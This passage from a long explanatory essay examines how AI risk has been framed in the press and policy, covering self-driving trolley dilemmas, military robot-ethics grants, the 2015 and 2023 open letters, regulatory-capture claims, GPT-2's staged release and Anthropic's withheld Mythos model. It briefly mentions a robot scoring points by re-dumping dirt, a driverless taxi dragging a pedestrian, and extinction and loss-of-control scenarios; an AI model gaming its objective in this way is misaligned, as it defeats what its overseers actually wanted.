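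Philosophers also object that counting votes doesn't show what is right. Even if most people preferred to save an executive over a homeless person, a carmaker shouldn't act on that preference. The researchers partly agree. They say that public preferences need not be the main guide to policy, but that people who hate the rules won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road.

Their best reply is that the trolley problem exaggerates a choice that cars make all the time. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* describes the subject as how cars should distribute unavoidable risk among road users. For example, a car passing a cyclist while a lorry comes the other way puts the cyclist in more danger if it keeps close, and its own passenger in more danger if it moves over. Suppose that over a billion such passes, keeping close would kill six cyclists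 and two passengers, while moving over would kill three cyclists and four passengers. Moving over would save one life overall but double the passenger deaths. Whoever programs the car's position in the lane has to choose between them, even though no single pass looks like a dilemma.

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan address engineers using the example of a bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle in a crash but makes the crash worse for any pedestrian it hits, so it moves risk from one group of people to another without anyone choosing a victim.

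This reply works better for the 2016 study than for the Moral Machine. The study's surveys covered how to share risk between passengers and people outside the car, which is a real design question. The Moral Machine also includes athletes, executives and criminals, whom a car has no good way of recognising. Players who think such traits should not count can show this only by ignoring them in all 13 accidents.

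### What the rules say

In 2017, the year before the Moral Machine results came out, a German government ethics commission said that in a dilemma a car must put human life before animal life and must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues discuss these rules at length and warn of a strong backlash when a car kills children in such a dilemma. Any reporter who read their paper in 2018 had an official answer to the question about children and the elderly.

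Germany put the ban on weighing personal features into its road traffic law in 2021. A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles contains the same ban and also forbids prioritising the people inside the vehicle over those outside. This largely answers the headline question about the owner's life. Neither law settles whether a car may steer into one person to save several. On liability, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person sitting in the car, responsible for how a self-driving car drives.

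By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and their worst publicity had come from failures more ordinary than trolley-problem dilemmas. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision, an error that an answer to the trolley problem would not have prevented.

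### The Navy's moral robots

Military robots raise the question of machine morality more directly, because some of them carry weapons. Campaigners use "killer robots" to mean weapons that would select and attack people without a human decision. In May 2014 reporters linked these weapons to a grant for research on robot morality.

The money came from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. In *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, a Defense One news article, Tucker (2014) gives the sum as $7.5 million over five years and names five universities: Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. According to the Tufts press release, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer supplied the main team, and people from Georgetown and Yale were consultants.

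Tucker ties the grant to talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations that week, where Noel Sharkey was debating the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin had argued that robots need not behave perfectly in war, only better than human soldiers, who follow the rules of engagement less consistently. Sharkey told Tucker that a robot might follow its designer's rules but "won't really care", because it doesn't know what it means to suffer. A robot that never broke the laws of war could therefore meet Arkin's standard and still have no morals by Sharkey's.

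Tucker's article is alarming in places but well informed. Tucker reports that the US military prohibits fully autonomous lethal robots, but that three senior officials could change the policy without asking Congress. The article also quotes Paul Bello, who ran the Navy's programme, on robots that choose whom to rescue or treat first in a disaster.

The story lost detail as other outlets picked it up. Gizmodo's *The Military’s Spending Millions to Build Robots with Morals* described a Pentagon programme "that will scare your socks off". International Business Times reported an attempt to build a robot "with a consciousness, quite like humans", perhaps confusing consciousness with conscience. Smithsonian Magazine covered the grant in a story about killer robots and the rules of war.

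University publicity put more emphasis on rescue and medical care. When Brown University (2014) interviewed the psychologist Bertram Malle, one of the project's leaders, he talked about a rescue robot in earthquake rubble and a medical robot whose patient begs for morphine when the doctor can't be reached. He didn't mention weapons, but reporters had good reason to, since Bello had told Tucker that the Navy couldn't take robots in combat zones "completely off the table".

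Tucker also suggests that robots capable of "moral math" might calm "rising public anger and mistrust" over armed drones. He doesn't attribute this idea to anyone, and the Navy's paperwork gives it little support. The Office of Naval Research's *Broad Agency Announcement* invited universities to propose research on 23 topics, from ocean noise to sleep and memory. Bello was in charge of the last topic, "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", which offered up to $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million in total. The grant almost certainly came from this topic. In the description, the Navy asks for robots that can reason about right and wrong when the rules of warfare don't settle what to do, and gives controlling damage on a ship and evacuating the wounded as examples. It doesn't mention autonomous weapons or public opinion, though it does ask what would make the system's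 users trust it.

The dates also count against the idea that public worry created the programme. Universities had to submit their first outlines by 9 October 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, the same month that a UN investigator called for a moratorium on such weapons. General unease about armed robots was older, as Markoff's article shows, and it may have influenced someone at the Navy, but nothing in the call for proposals suggests that it did.

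A year after the call, Bello did give a political reason. In a set of slides, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he writes that the research "responds directly" to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued that directive in November 2012, after the deadline for outlines, so it can hardly have prompted the call unless Bello knew it was coming. He was certainly aware of public fears by then. On one slide he asks "Is dystopia imminent?" and urges people to stop discussing whether to build machines that face moral choices and start discussing how. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the audience, summed up the talk in a tweet, saying that the military had no plans to take people out of the loop. EUCog's *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* reprints the tweet.

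Public worry affected how Bello defended the programme and how reporters described it, but it probably didn't lead to the grant, because the universities had won it before Defense One wrote about the programme.

They spent much of it on questions that had little to do with combat. The publications listed in Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* deal with how a robot should refuse an order, learn the norms of a place or touch a person. One of the papers, on whether to sacrifice one person for the good of many, found that people apply different moral norms to robots and humans. It won an award at a 2015 conference on human-robot interaction.

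## The open letters of 2015 and 2023

Experts who agree that a danger deserves attention may disagree about how likely it is, how it would come about and what to do about it. Organisers of an open letter who want many signatures therefore leave those questions out, so reporters have little to write about except who signed.

Three public statements brought AI risk into the news. Two came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014. In January 2015 it published a letter on research priorities, and in March 2023 it published another asking for a pause in AI development. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a single sentence about the risk of human extinction from AI.

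### Hawking and Musk

In December 2014 the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new computer speech system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking said that simple AI had been very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". According to BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, his reason was essentially that humans evolve too slowly to compete with the kind of intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

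Hawking had written a newspaper article on the subject with Tegmark and others that May, so the remark reflected a view he already held. But he made it in answer to a question about his software, and he had nothing to sell. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Neither man gave much evidence for his forecast, so readers could only decide whether to trust a famous physicist or a man who knew more about software.

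Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had used more colourful language in October, when he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reprints his remarks at length, including a call for regulatory oversight. CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015) quotes the remark about the demon but leaves out the call for oversight.

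### A mild letter and its headlines

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, invited no reporters so that people could speak freely. It published its open letter on 11 January.

Most of the 2015 letter is about progress in AI and its possible benefits, such as ending disease and poverty. The signatories recommend more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their strongest warning is about "potential pitfalls". They don't mention extinction or regulation, or ask anybody to slow down.

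People with very different opinions signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories include Hawking and Musk, but also Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical 2009 panel. Yann LeCun, who then headed Facebook's AI laboratory and later became one of the best-known critics of warnings about extinction, signed too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, long before he complained about AI fearmongering.

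The letter's reasoning was in a longer document, which the institute attached and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published under the same title. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He and his colleagues divide the problem into questions an engineer could work on: whether the system meets its specification, whether the specification was right, how to keep intruders out, and how people can correct a system that is already running. A specification might be wrong if, for example, it gives a cleaning robot a point for every gram of dirt it collects, because the robot could score well by emptying its bag on the floor and starting again.

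Russell and his colleagues also discuss machines that surpass people at most mental tasks. They don't estimate how likely such machines are, but they argue that few researchers could be very confident that they will never arrive. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

Reporters made the 2015 letter sound more dramatic than it was. BBC News ran the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the signatories pledged nothing and wanted more research. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* for the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, used a picture of the Terminator. He also said the institute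 wanted more regulation, but none of the sentences he quoted from the letter asks for it. The news agency AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), was calm and accurate.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked this coverage within days, pointing out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anybody who worked on the letter. The BBC had instead reused Hawking's line from December. Selman told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. He thought superintelligence was a subject for "a few people" to study. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about little else.

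Popular Science went too far in accusing the journalists of lying. The body of the BBC story is mostly a fair summary of the letter and the attached document, including its concerns about jobs and infrastructure. Reporters also did not invent the institute's interest in catastrophe, since its founders had set it up to prevent catastrophes. Soon, just after Musk gave the institute $10 million, the magazine's writer had to add an update to the article admitting that he had "underplayed" the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

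### What Musk's money paid for

Musk announced the gift on 15 January, four days after the letter appeared. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, adding that he agreed with them. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the institute's own announcement of the grants, Kumar (2015) concludes that the researchers' agreement moved Musk to give. Their agreement may have affected the timing. But Musk hardly needed persuading, since he was on the institute's advisory board and had been warning about AI for months.

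Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and in July the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided $1,186,000 of this, and Musk provided the rest.

The headlines were again about saving the world. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) borrows the name of the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control.

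Most of the projects were less dramatic than that, though a few teams did study superintelligence. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, wanted systems to notice when they were in a situation their designers had not foreseen. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a grant for a meeting in Washington about AI and jobs, which the applicants proposed as an antidote to the media's "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts". Musk, whose money funded the grant, had helped to create the headlines that the meeting was meant to counter.

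This case comes closest so far to fitting the accusation that researchers raise worries to win money. Researchers signed a letter calling for more research, and a wealthy donor funded it within the week. Some signatories received grants, including Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, president of the organisation behind the IJCAI conference. Russell sat on the institute's board and also received a grant. The New York Times' *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015) reports both facts but doesn't address whether they amount to a conflict of interest.

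Other evidence counts against the accusation. The grants averaged less than $200,000, and some ran for three years. Well-known professors in a booming field had easier ways to raise that much. They had also asked openly for research money, without exaggerating the danger.

Open Philanthropy's account of its own grant is more revealing than any of the news stories. The foundation noticed a "built-in tension" in dealing with the institute as both a partner and an applicant for money. The institute's estimate of how many good proposals it had received led the foundation to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found. This is a modest example of money affecting what people say, though it concerned the quality of applications and not the danger of AI.

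More money followed in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 to launch Russell's new centre at Berkeley, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced. The grant was nearly as large as the whole first round. Publicity may not explain it, since the foundation had already named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and saw both good and bad in public attention. One of its reservations about the 2015 grants was that attention to the field might lead to "counterproductive regulation".

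### Would alarm frighten funders away?

Others in AI worried that alarm would reduce the field's funding. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the letter, told CIO's reporter, "We can be terrified or we can analyze it," and warned that frightening one-liners could slow research or the funding it needed.

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known joke on the subject. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said at a conference that Fortune (2016) covered. At this stage he complained more about distraction than about funding. He told TIME that the debate kept governments from "the real ethical issues facing AI". In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) he said that talk of evil AI was covering up a much more serious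 problem, the loss of jobs. (Researchers later tested by experiment whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms.)

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, made the argument about money in full. Its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, went to the worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won the 2015 award with 27% of a public vote. They beat nine other nominees, including campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that restricted cameras that read number plates.

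ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less research and slower adoption, so that everyone loses the productivity and higher wages AI would have brought. In his announcement, he didn't name a grant, budget or investment that anybody had cut. He also admitted the irony that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk, the alarmist he most wanted to criticise.

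Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, had replied as soon as the nominations came out. They wrote that AI had received more investment than ever during the debate. Their best example was OpenAI, a research laboratory that Musk and others had founded that month with pledges of $1 billion. They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide risks to protect their funding. They argued that a real accident would harm public confidence more than a warning would, citing the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in 2010 that automated trading made worse.

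Events since then support Russell and Tegmark, as no AI winter followed the alarm of 2015. Investment might have grown even faster without the headlines, but fear may instead have increased it. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to ensure that advanced AI would benefit everyone, and in November 2022 their laboratory, by then a company with billions of dollars from Microsoft, released ChatGPT.

### Six months and 22 words

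The Future of Life Institute's second letter on the future of AI was much bolder. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could check. The signatories also wanted new regulators, labels to identify AI-made content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

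More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Musk, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some early signatures were fake, an embarrassing mistake in a kind of story that depends on names. LeCun had to explain that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the premise.

The letter's questions ranged from whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda to whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", so someone worried about any one of them could sign. *Wired* reported that August that two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, had contacted the first hundred signatories to ask about their motives and found that relatively few thought AI was about to threaten humanity itself. Reporters could have asked signatories the same question in March, but most coverage treated them as a group with a single fear.

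The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement, published on 30 May, puts "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The first few hundred signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. None of these three chief executives had signed the pause letter, which, unlike the May statement, would have restricted their companies.

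The organisers kept the 2023 statement short to show how many experts took the danger seriously, whatever they thought should be done. That is useful information, and reporters were right to treat it as news. Headlines such as the BBC's, about experts warning that AI could lead to extinction, matched the text much better than those of 2015 had.

Readers still couldn't tell how AI might kill everyone. The BBC went further than many outlets by listing some scenarios from the center's website, including chemical weapons designed with AI, destabilising misinformation, the concentration of power and human dependence on machines. It also quoted researchers who thought the fears overblown. But misinformation and dependence wouldn't kill everyone without some further step, which the article didn't explain. Reporters could also have asked each signatory for a rough probability, or what evidence would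 change their mind.

Some reporters did ask about money. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a main funder of the Future of Life Institute, and New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* introduced the institute as "Elon Musk-backed". This was true but out of date, because in 2021 the institute had received a far larger donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum network. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* points out that this donation, made in cryptocurrency, was worth more than half a billion dollars. Politico drew attention to its size only in March 2024, a year after the letter.

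They also missed that Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before the date on the letter. They could not easily have known this, because the press found out in April. A new company would benefit if its rivals stopped for six months, so Musk had a specific financial motive, but he was only one of thousands of signatories.

Freethink blames the alarming coverage partly on readers. A *Guardian* journalist said his paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. In April 2023, two months before he took a government job, the investor Ian Hogarth warned of "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*. His essay was the most-read story on the paper's website that day.

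### What followed, and what caused it

Britain is often cited as an example of a government that acted because of the letters. By the end of 2023 it had set up a £100 million AI taskforce under Hogarth, held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and begun turning the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement can have prompted the government to create the taskforce, which it announced in a foreign and security policy review on 13 March, before either existed. The government set the budget on 24 April, after the pause letter but five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain the budget. At the time, ministers talked mainly about helping Britain build and adopt AI.

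The letters more plausibly affected what the money was for. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, and the government's account mentioned existential threats. After the extinction statement came out, Sunak said he wanted people to know that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He announced the summit on 7 June, and Hogarth's appointment followed within two weeks. From then on, the taskforce concentrated on testing the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. But it is impossible to say how much the 22-word statement contributed, because Sunak had heard the same warnings from the executives in person and wanted Britain to lead in something.

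In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order followed the letters, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT and a summer of hearings. During a weekend at Camp David, Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as the villain, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

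Nobody paused development. Musk announced his company's launch in July, and Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Investors had seen how many people were using ChatGPT, which is enough to explain their enthusiasm. Lee Vinsel's idea of criti-hype would suggest that the investment was a reward for frightening people, but Microsoft had agreed to put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI in January, before either text, and Anthropic raised $450 million a week before the extinction statement.

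### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also argued, more convincingly than they had about investors, that the companies that warned about extinction wanted laws their smaller competitors could not afford to obey. This would be regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

A licence costs much the same whoever applies for it. If testing, lawyers and paperwork came to $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would barely notice, while a start-up with $5 million would have to close. Open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models, can't watch what users do with a model after its release, so a law that holds them responsible for misuse could stop them from releasing anything. The large companies sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, and free models are among their main competitors.

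The timing in 2023 looked suspicious. On 16 May Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023) notes that Ng had taught Altman at Stanford. That October Ng told *The Australian Financial Review*, in remarks reprinted by 80 Level, that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source.

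Ng went into more detail in a written statement for a Senate forum. He accepts that some people who promote these fears are sincere. But he writes that large companies want rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, that non-profits raise money to fight dangers they have conjured up, and that individuals gain fame and speaking fees. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which he was still accusing the big laboratories of fearmongering.

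In October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI, a catastrophe he considered far more likely than extinction.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. David Sacks, Trump's White House adviser on AI, replied in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

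The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists believed in the cause, and the bootleggers wanted to get rid of legal competition. Frightened academics could likewise provide the moral argument for a law that companies support for profit. The result would be the same even if the academics meant every word of their warning.

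### The replies

If the companies wanted regulation, they should have welcomed SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It covered models costing more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and so did Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Ng and LeCun. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

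*TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. A critic can reasonably suspect that companies want only the rules they write themselves, and OpenAI did say it preferred federal rules to Californian ones. But if supporting and opposing a rule both count as evidence of capture, no company could ever clear itself. A better test is whether a particular rule costs newcomers more than it costs large firms, and SB 1047 was written mainly for large firms.

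Amodei used much the same test when he answered Sacks in October 2025. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a milder California law that Newsom had signed the month before. Its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes almost every start-up. Sacks has a stronger point about the cost of obeying different laws in many states, which a small company may have to pay before it reaches any threshold. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and the administration he worked for wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

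Many signatories had no AI company to protect. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers also signed the extinction statement, as did professors in other fields. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies routinely play the danger down. It says that we can judge how far to trust a chief executive by their motives, but that it would be strange to conclude from those motives that AI is harmless.

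Ng would answer that non-profits and professors profit as well. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to an institute funded by donations, and a colleague there received one of the 2015 grants. But this version of the charge applies to nearly everyone who speaks in public about AI, including those who make the charge. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. Their interests don't make them wrong about licensing, either.

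The critics have good grounds for saying that licensing could protect large companies and that Altman asked for it. They haven't shown that the warnings were invented for that purpose, and the licensing was never adopted.

### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico directed the charge at a new target. After an investigation, it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of people working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tani (2025) writes in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by the foundation and found its fellows in the offices of Democratic senators.

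Politico raised the concern that a billionaire's foundation was steering lawmakers towards extinction risk and towards licences that would help the leading AI companies. The foundation had ties to those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Politico's reporters asked who was paying and what the funders might want, which Freethink says most coverage of AI warnings failed to ask.

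Horizon answered that it takes no positions on policy, does not choose fellows for their opinions and lets the offices that host them direct their work. Outside groups have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices can rarely afford scientists. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Senators were therefore getting free advice funded by companies that sold AI as well as by people who feared it.

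The fellows' influence is harder to establish. Two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in September 2023, but no such bill became law in that Congress. Politico's stories had a clearer effect on Open Philanthropy. Tani reports that they bothered the foundation, which in 2025 hired more people with political communications experience and changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

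## Models withheld as too dangerous, 2019 and 2026

The signatories of the open letters warned about AI in general, but in 2019 and again in 2026, a company warned that a model it had just built was too dangerous to release to the public. Such a warning can also serve as advertising, and reporters had to judge the danger while the company decided who could try the model.

### A text generator that OpenAI kept back

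On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. It estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned to do this from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected by following links that Reddit users had liked.

For the best-known sample of GPT-2's writing, a researcher wrote two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model turned them into a fluent news story with quotations from an invented biologist, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI disclosed that the model had needed ten tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also acknowledges that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about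 half of its attempts were reasonable.

OpenAI's researchers worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse. They published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model. In their announcement, which also mentioned that OpenAI was hiring, they called this an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that others could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss when to publish risky research.

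OpenAI had briefed reporters beforehand and let several of them try the full model. When *The Guardian*'s reporter typed in the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, GPT-2 continued the story with a narrator driving to a new job in Seattle. *The Guardian*'s headline said the generator "may be too dangerous to release", and *Wired* left out the "may". *Metro*, a free British newspaper, told readers that OpenAI had to keep the system locked up for the good of humanity.

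"Too dangerous" is a fair summary of OpenAI's decision, but it leaves out how unsure the researchers were. They never used the phrase in their announcement, yet by the end of the year reporters were attributing it to OpenAI, as in The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the model as a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also led research at Nvidia, told OpenAI on Twitter that "what you are doing is opposite of open" and accused it of spreading fear. She and others also objected that reporters had tried the model before researchers could. This was a good objection, because reporters could judge whether a paragraph read well, but it takes a researcher to measure how often the model fails or whether software can detect its writing. Other experts took OpenAI's side. Jeremy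 Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, told *The Verge* that he had been warning people for a while about machines that could flood the internet with plausible prose.

### What happened when OpenAI released it

In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching how people used them. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions to study possible misuse. Oren Etzioni approved of the caution but questioned whether the model deserved so much fuss.

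Two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. The full version was also only slightly more convincing than the half-size one that was already public. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of its news stories 6.9 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the half-size version.

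When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using the model for spam, but no sign that anyone had done so. It added that it could not know about every threat.

A student soon showed that the worry was reasonable. In October 2019 Max Weiss of Harvard used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people Weiss tested could not tell them from comments by humans. He then told the agency what he had done. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much better later models. None of the campaigns had reached many people. OpenAI was therefore right in 2019 about how people would misuse such models, but GPT-2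 was too unreliable to be much use to propagandists.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

Microsoft announced on 22 July 2019 that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, five months after the headlines about GPT-2 and four months after OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm to attract investors. People who suspect that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt may point to this timing.

The deal had begun earlier, when Sam Altman first pitched OpenAI to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference in the summer of 2018. An email from June 2019, made public five years later in an antitrust case against Google, shows Microsoft's reasons more clearly. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. He had dismissed laboratories such as OpenAI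 and Google's DeepMind while they were competing to win at games, but took them more seriously once they built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

GPT-2 may well have been one of the models Scott had in mind, so it may have helped OpenAI get the money. But Scott was writing about what the models could do, and he doesn't mention press coverage or danger in the public part of his email. No other known evidence connects the investment with the headlines.

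### Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. They later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it was too good at hacking.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that the news was already partly public. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post that described the model and its risks to cybersecurity.

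According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. This skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to acquire it too. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that Clark made the same point the following week.

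In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After the free period, participants would pay five times the price of Anthropic's best public model, so the project helped defenders but also introduced some of the world's richest companies to an expensive new product.

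Most of the coverage took the warning at face value. NBC's report was titled "Anthropic says newest AI model is too powerful to release to public", according to Small Wars Journal's *Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Thomas Friedman, a columnist at *The New York Times*, interrupted his commentary on a war with Iran to discuss Mythos. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) compares the rush to repair software with the preparations for the year 2000, when programmers feared that old computers would misread the date. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) was more measured and suggested that the real risks might already exist, but *Fortune* illustrated it with a hooded hacker in a white mask.

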